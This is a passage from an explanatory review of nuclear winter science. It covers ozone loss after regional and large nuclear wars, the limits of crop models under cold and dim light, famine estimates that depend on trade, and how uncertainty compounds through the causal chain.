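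By then researchers called the effect "UV spring", because the ultraviolet light would follow the nuclear winter, but they had no reliable estimate of how much ozone would be lost or for how long. In *Massive global ozone loss predicted following regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2008) attribute this to the older models, which did not reach high enough to show smoke rising into the upper stratosphere or run long enough to show how temperature affects the reactions.

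A laboratory test from the same period shows how easily a separate test can miss such an effect. deHaas, Fristrom and colleagues, in *Smoke Scavenging by Atmospheric Ozone as a Possible Factor* (1986), tested whether ozone would clean up smoke and shorten a nuclear winter. They burned toluene or xylene in a smoky lantern, collected the smoke in a large plastic bag, let the coarse particles settle overnight and then added ozone. The smoke lost half its ability to block light within half an hour to two hours. They calculated that the same loss would take weeks to months in the atmosphere, where ozone is less concentrated.

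The experimenters knew that the reaction might also use up ozone, but they measured how quickly the smoke disappeared. They kept the mixture at room temperature and did not simulate sunlight, so the smoke could not heat the air as it would in the stratosphere, and the experiment could not have revealed ozone loss caused by that heating. Their hopeful result has not held up either, as Mills and colleagues cite later measurements in which ozone reacts with soot so rarely that the reaction would hardly matter over several years.

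### How warm air loses its ozone

Mills and colleagues combined a climate model that included detailed chemistry with a model of soot particles. They placed 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere over Pakistan and simulated the following ten years. They then repeated the simulation with soot that did not heat the air, so any difference in ozone between the two runs came from the heating. Neither run included chemical reactions on the soot. They also left out nitrogen oxides from the bombs, because the fireballs of 15-kiloton weapons do not reach the stratosphere.

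Rain removed a fifth of the soot within ten days, and self-lofting carried the rest into the stratosphere, some of it to almost 80 kilometres. The stratosphere stayed 30 to 60 °C warmer than normal throughout the first year, which affected ozone in several ways.

Ozone was lost most quickly through its direct reaction with single oxygen atoms, O₃ + O → 2 O₂. This reaction is faster in warmer air because more molecules have enough energy to react. At heights of 20 to 30 kilometres, where most ozone is, it became three to six times as fast at the same concentrations, and the reaction of nitric oxide with ozone became two to four times as fast. The direct reaction caused the largest losses in the first months, then slowed because less ozone was left.

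Reactions with nitrogen oxides became the main cause of ozone loss, and the changed circulation increased their effect. The rising plume carried up air rich in nitrous oxide (N₂O), a gas from soils and combustion that partly turns into nitric oxide in the stratosphere. The circulation that normally carries stratospheric air back down then slowed to less than half its usual speed for several years, so the nitrogen oxides stayed longer. They destroyed more ozone than usual for about eight years.

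Water vapour had a smaller effect. Air normally loses most of its moisture as it passes through a very cold layer on its way into the stratosphere. The soot warmed this layer and let more water through, in places more than twice the usual amount. Some of the water broke up into reactive fragments that destroy ozone. One of the reactions involved nearly doubled in speed, but it still destroyed less than a tenth as much ozone as either of the other two routes.

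The ozone layer also partly repaired itself. With less ozone high up, more ultraviolet light reached the air below and split more oxygen there, which made new ozone. This limited the loss in the tropics to about 10 percent in the first few years, but the loss elsewhere was much larger.

| Region | Ozone loss in the first five years after 5 Tg of soot |
|---|---|
| Global average | 20–25% |
| Middle latitudes | 25–45% |
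| Far north | 50–70% |

With 1 Tg of soot, global ozone loss peaked at 8 percent, about a third of the loss with 5 Tg. Even a much smaller amount of smoke could therefore noticeably damage the ozone layer.

The hundred bombs in this war have a combined yield of 1.5 megatons. The superpower war for which the National Research Council calculated a 17 percent ozone loss in 1985 was more than 4,000 times as powerful. Mills and colleagues still predicted a larger and longer-lasting loss because they included a process that the earlier calculation left out. Their result depends on the disputed estimate of 5 Tg of soot and on a fixed particle size, which prevented the soot from clumping and falling out sooner.

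### Heat and chemistry together

Ozone loss is an example of a missing link. Modellers could learn how much sunlight soot absorbs from optical measurements, and how high smoke rises by observing wildfires. Chemists could measure in the laboratory how temperature affects each reaction. None of these tests alone would have shown that a small nuclear war could thin the ozone layer for years. Surface temperature measurements, which were used to test the Pinatubo forecast, would not have shown it either.

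A climate model can simulate the heating accurately but miss the ozone loss if it does not include the chemistry that the heat speeds up. When Robock and others simulated 150 Tg of soot in 2007, their model did not calculate the chemistry as the stratosphere changed. A chemistry model that keeps the stratosphere at its normal temperature also misses the loss, because it leaves out the heating. Coupe and colleagues included both heating and chemistry in their 2019 simulation of 150 Tg, but the smoke in their model did not dim the light that drives the chemical reactions, so they did not report the ozone loss.

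Researchers closed that gap in 2021 with simulations in which smoke could both heat the air and shade it. With 5 Tg of smoke, shading made almost no difference to ozone. With 150 Tg, it increased the global loss by about 15 percentage points, to a peak of 75 percent.

Sunlight drives both the formation and the destruction of ozone. Under 150 Tg of soot, heat alone would have nearly tripled reaction rates, but the darkness cut them to less than a quarter of normal, and very little new ozone formed. Reactions involving fragments of water, which had mattered little after the small war, became more important than usual for 15 years. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and fires, the sole concern of the 1975 report, added only about 5 percentage points to the global loss for a few years.

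The main cause of ozone loss therefore depends on the size of the war. With 5 Tg of smoke, ozone declines mainly because it breaks down faster in warmer air, but with 150 Tg, the lack of light to form new ozone matters more than the heat. A modeller who had tested the effect of shading only in the smaller case could reasonably have left it out of the model, and would then have underestimated the loss in the larger one.

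The simulations of the smaller war agree fairly well. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, a 2014 study that also simulated the oceans' response, found an average loss of 20 percent and up to 50 percent near the poles. The 2021 simulations gave a peak loss of about 25 percent, but the ozone recovered sooner, within 12 years, because the soot clumped and fell out faster. These studies all used versions of the same atmospheric model, so they could share an error. Stenke and colleagues used a different model and also found a large loss.

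### First dark, then exposed

Soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so exposure at the ground depends on whether ozone loss or shading by soot has the larger effect.

Suppose the normal ozone layer has an optical depth of 2 at some ultraviolet wavelength. Losing 75 percent of the ozone removes 1.5 of this. If soot adds a depth of s, the direct beam at the ground changes by a factor of e^(1.5 − s). The surface is better protected than usual until the soot's depth falls below 1.5, after which it is worse protected. The table gives invented cases for the same wavelength.

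| Optical depth of soot | Ozone lost | Ultraviolet light at the ground, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 165% |
| 0.07 | 25% | 154% |

The first three rows resemble the years after a very large war, when the soot clears before the ozone recovers. The last row resembles a war that produces 5 Tg of soot, which is too thin to give much protection even at the start. In reality, ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths much more strongly than others, so the average change across them is smaller.

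The 2021 simulations followed this pattern. After 5 Tg of smoke, the global average of ultraviolet-B, the band that causes most sunburn, rose by up to 10 percent. After 150 Tg, it fell sharply at first, then rose above normal after about seven years, by as much as 20 percent, and stayed high for another eight years.

Some local changes were much larger than the average. On the UV Index, which weather services use to warn people about sunburn, 11 and above is extreme. In the large war, the index reached 35 in the tropics and more than 45 in the far south in summer, mostly between the fifth and eighth years. By then, survivors would have lived through years of darkness, and as the light returned their crops would face a new kind of damage from UV.

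These figures are for clear skies. They also depend on the soot disappearing faster than the ozone recovers, and nobody has observed either process on this scale.

### What eruptions and wildfires add

Ozone can also be lost through reactions on the surface of particles, and real events have tested this mechanism. The best-known case is the ozone hole over Antarctica. Industrial gases have added chlorine to the stratosphere, most of it in compounds that do not harm ozone. Reactions on the particles of very cold polar clouds turn some of these compounds into forms that destroy ozone.

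According to the National Academies committee, satellite-era eruptions, the largest of which was Pinatubo, clearly showed that sulphate haze destroys ozone through reactions on its droplets. The committee also cites Solomon and colleagues (2023), who studied chlorine chemistry on smoke from the Australian wildfires. Wildfire smoke contains organic alcohols and acids, and at middle latitudes it probably destroys more ozone than the same amount of volcanic material.

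This is evidence that the 2008 simulations missed a cause of ozone loss, since they left out reactions on the smoke. Such losses were hard to calculate then. Mills and colleagues noted that laboratory estimates of how often ozone breaks up when it hits a carbon surface ranged from one collision in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

The extra ozone loss seen after wildfires cannot simply be added to the forecast for a nuclear war. Chlorine chemistry depends on temperature, and the air around wildfire smoke did not stay as hot for as long as the stratosphere in the simulations. In Mills's 5 Tg run, the warm air kept polar clouds from activating chlorine, so the usual Antarctic ozone hole did not form in the first two years. Heat could similarly weaken the reactions on smoke. City smoke may also contain less organic material than wildfire smoke.

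Eruptions and wildfires therefore support the claim that particles in the stratosphere can destroy ozone, but they hardly test the forecast that extreme heating would do so. Pinatubo warmed the stratosphere only about a tenth as much as the 5 Tg of soot in the simulated war. To test the heating and the chemistry together, researchers would need a much larger plume of dark smoke than any yet observed.

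### A small war in the tropics

The location of a war may matter as much for ozone as the amount of soot. Zhuo and colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 5 Tg of soot and one between the United States and Russia with 16 Tg. The smaller war destroyed more than 400 Tg of ozone, about 12 percent of the world's total, and the larger one destroyed a comparable amount. The India-Pakistan war, which was further south, therefore destroyed about three times as much ozone per tonne of soot. The title of their conference abstract describes the smaller war's ozone loss as "greater", but the results in the abstract support only a similar loss.

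A likely explanation is that smoke over South Asia gets more sunlight and reaches the rising air of the tropics more easily, so more of it ends up high in the stratosphere. If so, the total number of weapons a treaty allows would be a poor guide to the danger to the ozone layer, as total megatonnage was in the 1980s.

The 12 percent loss is about half the 25 percent peak in the 2021 simulations of the same amount of soot, although both teams used versions of the same atmospheric model. Part of the difference may be that the 12 percent is not a peak, since the abstract doesn't say what period it covers. The newer version may also simulate the smoke or the chemistry differently.

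When Zhuo and colleagues added organic matter to the soot, the ozone loss grew. Pausata, a member of the team, had found in 2016 that organic matter could make particles fall out of the atmosphere sooner, which might shorten the cooling. Organic matter could therefore make the later years of a nuclear winter milder while making the ozone damage worse.

The 2025 National Academies review lists both smoke and nitrogen oxides as causes of ozone loss after a nuclear war. The committee wants future simulations to combine the heating, the full chemistry of the lower and upper atmosphere, and reactions on organic smoke particles. These simulations would also need estimates of how much water vapour and nitric oxide burning cities send up with the soot, and the committee found that researchers know little about either.

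## Can crop and food models be trusted in sudden cold and darkness?

To estimate how many people would go hungry after a nuclear war, researchers feed simulated weather into crop models and then make assumptions about food stores, livestock and trade. The estimate could therefore be wrong even if the weather forecast were perfect. The crop models reproduce many features of recent harvests, but none of those harvests followed years of cold and dim light.

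### How a crop model works

A crop model simulates a field day by day from sowing to harvest. It uses accumulated warmth, measured in degree-days, to calculate when the crop ripens. The plant does not develop below a base temperature, so each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds that base, or zero if the day is colder.

Suppose a maize variety needs 1,500 degree-days above a base of 8 °C, and the growing season normally averages 20 °C.

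| Cooling | Degree-days gained per day | Days to ripen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 125 |
| 1 °C | 11 | 136 |
| 3 °C | 9 | 167 |
| 6 °C | 6 | 250 |

If the field has a 150-day frost-free season, the crop still ripens after 1 °C of cooling, but 3 °C leaves no harvest. Data from slightly cool years would show only a delay of a week or two. Real crops behave similarly. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, cites an estimate that 3 °C of cooling would delay wheat in Canterbury by about 40 days. Further south, in Southland, grain might not ripen at all.

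The model also has to calculate how much the crop grows. In a simple version, the mass G that it gains in a day is

G = E × I × A × s

I is the sunlight reaching the field, A is the share of it that the leaves absorb, and E is the plant mass that each unit of absorbed light produces. The factor s, between 0 and 1, falls when the crop is too cold or lacks water or nitrogen. At harvest, part of the accumulated mass is grain.

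This formula makes growth proportional to light, which is roughly true only over a limited range. Leaves in full sun often get more light than they can use, so slight dimming may reduce a real crop's growth less than the formula predicts. In deep shade, a plant uses much of the sugar it makes to stay alive, so the formula may overestimate growth.

Crop models need a separate rule for frost damage, and modellers have chosen very different ones. In one well-known model, cold kills only wheat, and only at −25 °C. In another, most crops die at −8 °C. A night at −3 °C can kill maize in a real field, but it would not in either model.

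### What the models have been tested on

In *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020) compared six global crop models with harvests from 1981 to 2009. Simulated world maize yields varied almost exactly as much from year to year as real ones, and the models reproduced bad years such as the drought year of 1988. They did worse in 1993, partly because they cannot simulate floods. The modellers had adjusted two of the six models to match national yields from 1998 to 2007, which made the test somewhat easier for those two.

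The preprint *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* put 13 models through a harder test by looking only at extreme weather. The models mostly registered the effects of heat and drought but underestimated the losses. In very wet conditions, even the best model underestimated the loss in 83 percent of cases. The models did better when heat and drought came together, so a combination of stresses is not always harder to simulate than a single one. If the models have the same bias for cold, forecasts of harvests after a nuclear war are too optimistic.

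Researchers have used these models mainly to study global warming, and the National Academies committee found a shortage of studies of sudden cooling. The warming results cannot simply be reversed to predict the effects of cooling. In the models, world yields fall when the climate warms by more than about 0.5 to 1 °C without new crop varieties, but Jägermeyr and colleagues found that the same family of models predicts losses from cooling too. Farmers grow varieties suited to today's climate, so a large change in either direction harms their crops. Warming also comes with extra carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow, while a nuclear winter would add hardly any.

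The committee added that models calibrated on modern conditions may represent abrupt change poorly, and that too few experiments test how several stresses act together. It wants new models that can reproduce the effects of volcanic eruptions and rare cold extremes.

### Six models after a small war

Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated harvests after a war between India and Pakistan that released 5 Tg of soot. In the first five years, land areas cooled by 1.8 °C on average, rainfall fell by 8 percent and sunlight by 5 percent. The researchers ran the crop models on 29 years of real daily weather, adjusted by the climate model's monthly changes, so that each month kept its natural cold nights. This prevents a mild monthly average from hiding a killing frost, provided a war would not make the weather more variable. Variability did not increase in their climate simulations.

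| Crop | Average loss in the first five years | Spread between crop models |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 13% | ±1 |
| Wheat | 11% | ±8 |
| Rice | 3% | ±5 |
| Soybean | 17% | ±2 |

(The spread is one standard deviation, in percentage points. India and Pakistan are left out.)

Total calorie production from the four crops fell by 11 percent. The largest loss in any year since world records began in 1961 was less than 5 percent, in 2012. Losses were greatest in the north, where many crops no longer ripened, and Russia lost almost half its maize.

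The average depends a good deal on ordinary weather. In the fourth year after the war, the average maize loss was 14 percent, but it was 25 percent when the researchers applied the changes to the weather of 1992.

The wheat results are much less certain than the others, with losses in the worst year ranging from 3 to 30 percent. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it can flower, but only some models include this. The models also differ on frost damage and on how well snow protects the plants. These details matter little in a warming study but may determine the result in a cooling one. Rice, which grows mostly in warm countries, lost little on average, but the models differed on whether its harvest would shrink.

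The researchers also changed one climate feature at a time in five of the models, which gives the separate effects for the interaction formula introduced earlier. On average, colder air alone reduced maize production by 5.0 percent, weaker sunlight by 3.7, less rain by 2.5 and less infrared radiation by 0.9. These losses add up to 12.1 percent, the same as the loss with all four changes together, so the interaction is zero.

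This result is reassuring for a small war, but it describes only how the models behave. Each model responded differently to the separate changes, and their average may hide interactions that cancel each other out. The maize response was also roughly linear only for local cooling between 1.5 and 4 °C, and a large war would cause far more cooling than that.

### Larger wars and ultraviolet light

In 2022 researchers used a single crop model to simulate six wars with 5 to 150 Tg of soot. With 150 Tg, the air over cropland cooled by almost 15 °C at worst, compared with about 5 °C for the whole globe in the last ice age. This time the researchers used the climate model's own daily weather, because adjusting past weather is hard to justify for so large a change. But their crop model did not simulate frost killing crops. It also did not include winter wheat, so they assumed that winter wheat would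 suffer the same losses as spring wheat, although it had lost about twice as much as spring wheat in the six-model study.

Two other teams have since used different crop models. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, simulated maize in 38,572 places, according to ScienceAlert. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, simulated six major crops.

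| Study | 5 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jägermeyr and colleagues, six models | 11% | – | – |
| 2022 study, four crops | 7% | up to 50% | about 90% |
| Shi and colleagues, maize | 7% | – | 80% |
| Blouin and colleagues, six crops | – | 53% | 85% |

(Loss of production. The first two figures for 5 Tg are five-year averages, and most of the others are for the worst year.)

The models give similar results for the largest war, but their results can differ little once most northern fields can no longer ripen a crop. A medium-sized war is harder to model because many fields would be close to the limit for producing a crop, so a small error in the frost or ripening rules could change whether a model predicts any harvest there.

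Increased ultraviolet light is another danger, because the ozone layer would thin. Ultraviolet light slows plant growth, though it can also make crops more resistant to pests. In 2020 Jägermeyr and colleagues knew of no model that could calculate its effect on cereal harvests, and they left it out. Shi and colleagues included ultraviolet-B damage in their maize model, and the extra loss seems to matter only after the largest wars. After such a war, ultraviolet light would peak years after the worst of the darkness. If summers were still cold then, a crop that could survive either the cold or the ultraviolet light alone might fail under both. Crops in the high Andes and Tibet grow in cold and strong ultraviolet light, but farmers have selected those varieties over many generations.

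Organised comparisons between crop models could help researchers identify which rules cause the largest differences. The National Academies committee proposed one in 2025 for staple crops, covering ultraviolet light, surface ozone and fresh water. *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, 2026) describes a public collection of simulated climates, ultraviolet levels and crop yields for several wars, which should make comparisons easier. The largest published comparison of crop models for a nuclear war still seems to be the one from 2020, which covers only 5 Tg of soot.

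### Harvests after Tambora and Pinatubo

After Tambora erupted in 1815, the globe cooled by less than 1 °C for about a year, but crops failed widely the following summer and people starved. A small drop in the global average temperature can therefore ruin harvests where frost comes at the wrong time. Researchers can't use the disaster to check whether a crop model predicts the right loss, because nobody kept worldwide harvest records in 1816. Farmers also grew different varieties than they do today and had far less help from trade.

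Pinatubo is better documented, and its effect on food was different. Jägermeyr and colleagues count 1992, the coolest year after the eruption, among the favourable years for maize. Trade cannot explain that difference, because it does not determine how well maize grows. Global average temperature is evidently a poor guide to harvests, at least for small changes.

Researchers have also used Pinatubo to study how crops respond to light. Haze dims the sun, but it also scatters light, so more of it reaches shaded leaves. Some earlier studies disagreed about which effect is stronger. One found that the haze increased photosynthesis in the Harvard Forest in Massachusetts by 23 percent, and another found that it lowered maize yields by 5.4 percent.

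Clark, Kravitz and colleagues (2026) re-examined both results in *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains*. When they fitted the forest model to more years of data, allowed for the weather and applied it to wildfire smoke, the gain shrank to about 1 percent. The maize study had given every country the same weight, regardless of how much maize it grew. Weighting the countries by maize area reduced the loss to 3.0 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the remaining loss came from southern Africa, where a severe El Niño drought in 1992 had cut yields by about 40 percent. When the nine affected countries were excluded, almost no loss remained.

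The reanalysis is convincing about the drought, and it shows how easily an unrelated event can look like the effect of an eruption. Clark and colleagues also measured how wildfire smoke affected photosynthesis at four maize fields and four forests in the United States. Photosynthesis rose by 5 to 19 percent in the maize and 2 to 18 percent in the forests, partly because the air was cooler and moister on smoky days. A crop model that ignores scattered light may therefore overestimate the harm from a thin layer of smoke.

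However, to isolate the effect of light, the team used only measurements from hours when the temperature was between 20 and 30 °C. The smoke episodes were also short, and Clark and colleagues know of no research on how plants respond to altered light that lasts for years. Soot absorbs much more light than wildfire smoke does, so less light would scatter onto shaded leaves. We can therefore learn little from these measurements about how plants respond to dim light combined with cold.

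### Wheat that cannot stand up

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first experiment to grow staple crops under simulated nuclear winter. They put wheat, potatoes and canola, a kind of rapeseed, in growth chambers set to the light and temperature expected in an extreme case.

In the chamber that imitated the tropics, the temperature was 18 to 20 °C and the light was about a tenth of full midday sun. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average, and potatoes and canola did about as well as they normally do in fields. This suggests that dim light alone would not make farming impossible where temperatures stay mild enough.

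In the chamber that imitated a temperate region, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still harvest 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from plants lying flat. The wheat stayed upright in a control chamber with more light, and canola stayed upright in both chambers.

None of the existing crop models includes this kind of failure, according to *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, the preprint on the experiment. A model that omits it could calculate the mass of grain correctly and still overestimate the harvest. Running more crop models would not have revealed the mistake if all of them leave out stem strength.

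The experiment is too small to show how much food the world would lose this way. The tropical wheat results come from three well-watered pots and three dry ones, and the potato and canola results come from single pots. Plants in a chamber are also sheltered from wind, heavy rain and most pests. But even a few pots can show that something is missing from a model, and testing more wheat varieties would be fairly cheap.

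### Fertiliser and the missing farm supplies

Almost all the harvest forecasts above estimate how the weather would affect farms that otherwise work normally. Five of the six models in the 2020 study keep fertiliser at its usual level, and in the sixth, crops never run short of it. The 2022 study also leaves out shortages of fertiliser and fuel, which a war could cause even in countries far from the fighting. Such shortages, which Moersdorf and colleagues studied in 2024, would reduce yields even if the climate did not change.

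Combining this loss with the damage from cold requires a rule, and the predicted yield depends on which rule is used. In the invented field from earlier, multiplying the separate effects of cold and missing fertiliser gave 68 percent of the normal yield. In some crop models, only the most severe stress limits growth, because a plant held back by cold has less use for nitrogen. Those models would give 80 percent, the same yield as with cold alone.

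Real crops might also do worse than 68 percent. Cold slows the release of nitrogen in soil, so crops might depend more on fertiliser just when farmers cannot get it. Only trials with real plants could show which effect is stronger. The need for pesticides is similarly uncertain, because a cold year could reduce the number of pests or leave weakened plants less able to survive them.

### From a poor harvest to hunger

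Trade can turn a modest loss of food into a severe shortage. Suppose a country harvests 100 units of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If the harvest falls by 15 percent and the country feeds its own people first, it can export only 5 units, so its customers lose three-quarters of the grain they import from it.

Jägermeyr and colleagues used trade data to simulate how countries would respond to losses of maize and wheat. Each country first draws on its reserves, then adjusts its imports and exports, and finally cuts consumption. World reserves, which started at about 2.4 months' supply, covered most of the first year's loss, so consumption fell by only 1.2 percent. By the fourth year the reserves were almost gone, consumption was down 13 percent, and 1.3 billion people lived in countries that had lost more than a fifth of their supply. Somalia, which imports most of its wheat, lost 92 percent.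 The United States, Brazil and Argentina lost less than 3 percent because they could keep what they normally export.

The researchers point out that governments might ban exports sooner than they do in this model. The model also leaves out people replacing one grain with another, which would ease some shortages.

The 2022 study assumes that international food trade stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. It adds a fishery model, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so they cannot replace lost grain. The study then estimates how many people would have no food at the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to survive.

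| Soot | People without food |
|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 926 million |
| 47 Tg | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 5.3 billion |

(Half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people. The total population is 6.7 billion, and deaths from the bombs are left out.)

In the 5 Tg case, the 255 million people would starve because no food crosses borders. The world as a whole would have 13.5 percent more food calories for people than before, because people would eat much of the grain that now goes to animals. By the study's calculation, stopping trade would leave about 5 percent of humanity, some 350 million people, without enough food even if there were no soot and farmers went on feeding their animals as usual.

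For mid-sized wars, too, the projected death toll depends as much on what people do about trade and livestock as on the weather. If people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg, though such perfect cooperation is unlikely. With 150 Tg, even equal sharing would not feed everyone.

### How much could adaptation help?

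Because farmers would not go on planting crops that had just failed, Shi and colleagues let the simulated farmers switch to faster-ripening maize as the climate cools. The team also proposes storing such seed in advance in "agricultural resilience kits", according to PreventionWeb. Local seed might be a poor substitute. In *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that many traditional varieties of barley, maize, rice and sorghum would no longer suit the places where farmers grow them.

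Blouin, Rivers and colleagues calculated that changing which crops grow where could double food production after 150 Tg of soot entered the atmosphere. If the soot cut production by 85 percent, doubling it would mean a rise from 15 to about 30 percent of normal. This could save many lives, but the researchers do not think it would prevent widespread famine.

They also found that farmers should plant more rice and maize if the cooling is mild, but hardy crops such as rapeseed if it is severe. The growth-chamber results support the second choice, since canola did not collapse in dim light as wheat did. But farmers would have to choose before anyone knew how cold it would become. They would also need seed, suitable machinery and some experience with the new crop.

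A more ambitious proposal is to produce "resilient foods", such as seaweed, mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* argues that these foods could provide balanced diets even after 150 Tg of soot. Its argument depends on how much industry, energy and trade survive. The 2022 study left these foods out and expressed doubt that people could make all the necessary changes in time for the second year.

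These proposals are a good reason not to treat 5.3 billion deaths as inevitable. But they depend on the same factories, fuel and shipping that supply fertiliser. If those fail, harvests would be smaller than the crop models predict, and the replacement foods would also be scarce.

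## How does uncertainty grow from link to link?

Any estimate of hunger after a nuclear war depends on uncertain numbers from every earlier link, including the fuel in the target cities, the lifetime of the smoke and the frost tolerance of crops. These uncertainties can combine to make the forecast worthless, but the total uncertainty can also be much smaller than the separate ones suggest.

### When errors multiply

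The earlier formula for soot multiplies the number of bombs by the area each one burns, the fuel load and several other factors. For a product like this, it helps to express errors as factors too. An uncertainty of a factor of 2 means here that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice the best estimate. On a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are steps of equal size, a factor of 2 is then one standard deviation.

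If Y is the product of four such quantities, then

ln Y = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + ln X₃ + ln X₄

When errors are independent, the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. Each of the four factors contributes (ln 2)², so the variance of ln Y is 4 × (ln 2)² and its standard deviation is 2 × ln 2, which equals ln 4. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 4. If all four estimates always erred together, the factor would be 16. It is smaller here because independent errors usually cancel in part.

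Errors can also be correlated, so that an overestimate of one quantity tends to come with an overestimate of another. For n factors with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

variance of ln Y = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between every pair | Uncertainty of the product | Range with a probability of about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | Factor of 4 | 1/16 to 16 times the central estimate |
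| 0.5 | Factor of about 9 | 1/80 to 80 times |
| 1 (fully correlated) | Factor of 16 | 1/256 to 256 times |

The links are rarely equally uncertain, and the most uncertain one usually contributes most of the uncertainty in the result. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and a fourth by a factor of 10, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Knowing the fourth factor exactly would reduce this to 3.3, while knowing the other three exactly would reduce it only to 10. The National Academies committee found the largest uncertainties in fires and emissions, and in ecosystems and society, but it did not rank its many research proposals. If the errors are independent and the studies cost about the same, this is a reason to study the most uncertain link first.

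### One assumption in several links

Errors in the nuclear winter chain are often correlated because the same assumption affects more than one link. The fuel load, for example, affects both the amount of soot and the height it reaches. Suppose a modeller assumes twice the true fuel load, which doubles the calculated soot. If the soot also rises higher in the model, and this doubles the share that reaches the stratosphere, the calculated amount there will be four times the true amount. Someone who treated the two errors as independent would expect them to combine to a factor of only about 2.7.

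Correlations can also be negative. If a model has too much moisture in the air, for example, it may lift the smoke too high but also wash out too much of it. If each error is a factor of 2 and their correlation is −0.5, their combined uncertainty is a factor of 2, no more than either alone.

Modeling the common cause is safer than guessing a correlation. In the fuel example, that means choosing one value for the fuel load and using it to calculate both the soot and the plume height.

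### Best estimates and average outcomes

Modellers often run each link at its best estimate and treat the result as the expected outcome. This works if every response is a straight line, but it can be badly wrong if one has a threshold. The maize in the earlier example needs 1,500 degree-days in a frost-free season of 150 days, so it ripens only if the cooling is 2 °C or less.

| Three equally likely amounts of cooling | Harvest at the middle value | Average harvest |
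|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 °C | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 °C | 0% | 33% |

A forecaster who used only the middle values would predict a full harvest in the first case and total failure in the second, but the average outcome in each case lies between those extremes. The world's harvest would fall more gradually than a single field's, because crops and growing seasons differ. But if a war cooled the globe more than expected, most fields would be colder than expected at once, so their losses would not cancel out.

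When a response is curved, the average can differ from the best estimate even without a threshold. In the product of four factors, an error of a factor of 4 can turn 1 unit into 4 or into 0.25. The possible increase of 3 units is larger than the possible decrease of 0.75, which pulls the average up. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is 2.6 times the central estimate when the errors are independent and 47 times when they are fully correlated.

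An average 47 times the best estimate is a reason to distrust the bell curve at its extremes. A city can't burn more fuel than it contains, and a country can't lose more than its whole harvest. Limits like these can greatly lower the average while hardly changing the central estimate.

### Does uncertainty always rise along the chain?

A link can widen or narrow the uncertainty it receives. In its summary, the National Academies committee wrote that overall uncertainty "increases monotonically" along the pathway, meaning that it only goes up. This holds for a product of independent factors, but not for every chain.

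Smoke with an optical depth of 2 blocks 86 percent of the direct beam, and smoke with a depth of 4 blocks 98 percent. A twofold range in depth therefore produces only about a 1.1-fold range in lost sunlight. The committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

A simple formula gives the condition for narrowing. Suppose the output of a link varies as its input raised to the power a. If the link adds an independent error of its own, then

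σ²(output) = a² × σ²(input) + σ²(link)

When a link's output is proportional to its input raised to the power a, uncertainty can't shrink across the link if a is 1 or more. If a is small, uncertainty can shrink even though the link adds its own error. For example, if the input is uncertain by a factor of 4, a is 0.2 and the link's error is a factor of 2, the output is uncertain by a factor of only about 2.1.

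The chain seems to contain some links that widen uncertainty and others that narrow it. In the Canadian simulations described earlier, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg made the long-run cooling 3.6 times as large, so cooling varied roughly as the amount of soot to the power 1.85. A twofold uncertainty in soot would therefore become a 3.6-fold uncertainty in cooling, before including any error in the link itself, although this estimate comes from only three runs for each amount. The peak cooling after a volcanic eruption varied roughly as climate sensitivity to the power 0.2, so that link narrows an uncertainty about sensitivity.

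The light-blocking link narrows uncertainty only when the smoke is thick, as in the first months after a very large war (see the earlier comparison of 5 and 150 Tg of soot). Even then, it doesn't narrow the uncertainty in forecasts of plant growth, which depends on the light that remains. Optical depths of 2 and 4 let through 14 and 2 percent of the direct beam, so a twofold range in optical depth becomes about a sevenfold range in direct light.

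Uncertainty about the number of weapons used may also shrink when it carries over to the amount of soot. According to the committee, some earlier studies assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, whereas about half is more likely. In *Nuclear winter scepticism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that using a third fewer weapons would reduce soot by less than a third, because the remaining weapons would hit places with more fuel on average. For example, if the last third of the weapons would have burned districts with half as much fuel as the others, leaving them out would cut the soot by 20 percent. This depends on attackers choosing the densest districts first, and the same participant accepted that attackers would probably not aim to burn as much as possible.

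Crop losses also level off, which helps explain why different crop models gave similar losses of about 80 to 90 percent after 150 Tg of soot. But an 80 percent loss would leave twice as much of the harvest as a 90 percent loss, which would matter to anyone trying to feed the survivors.

The committee's claim is therefore best understood as a practical warning. A forecast of famine depends on more unknowns than a forecast of smoke, but its range is not necessarily wider.

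### How researchers combine the uncertainties

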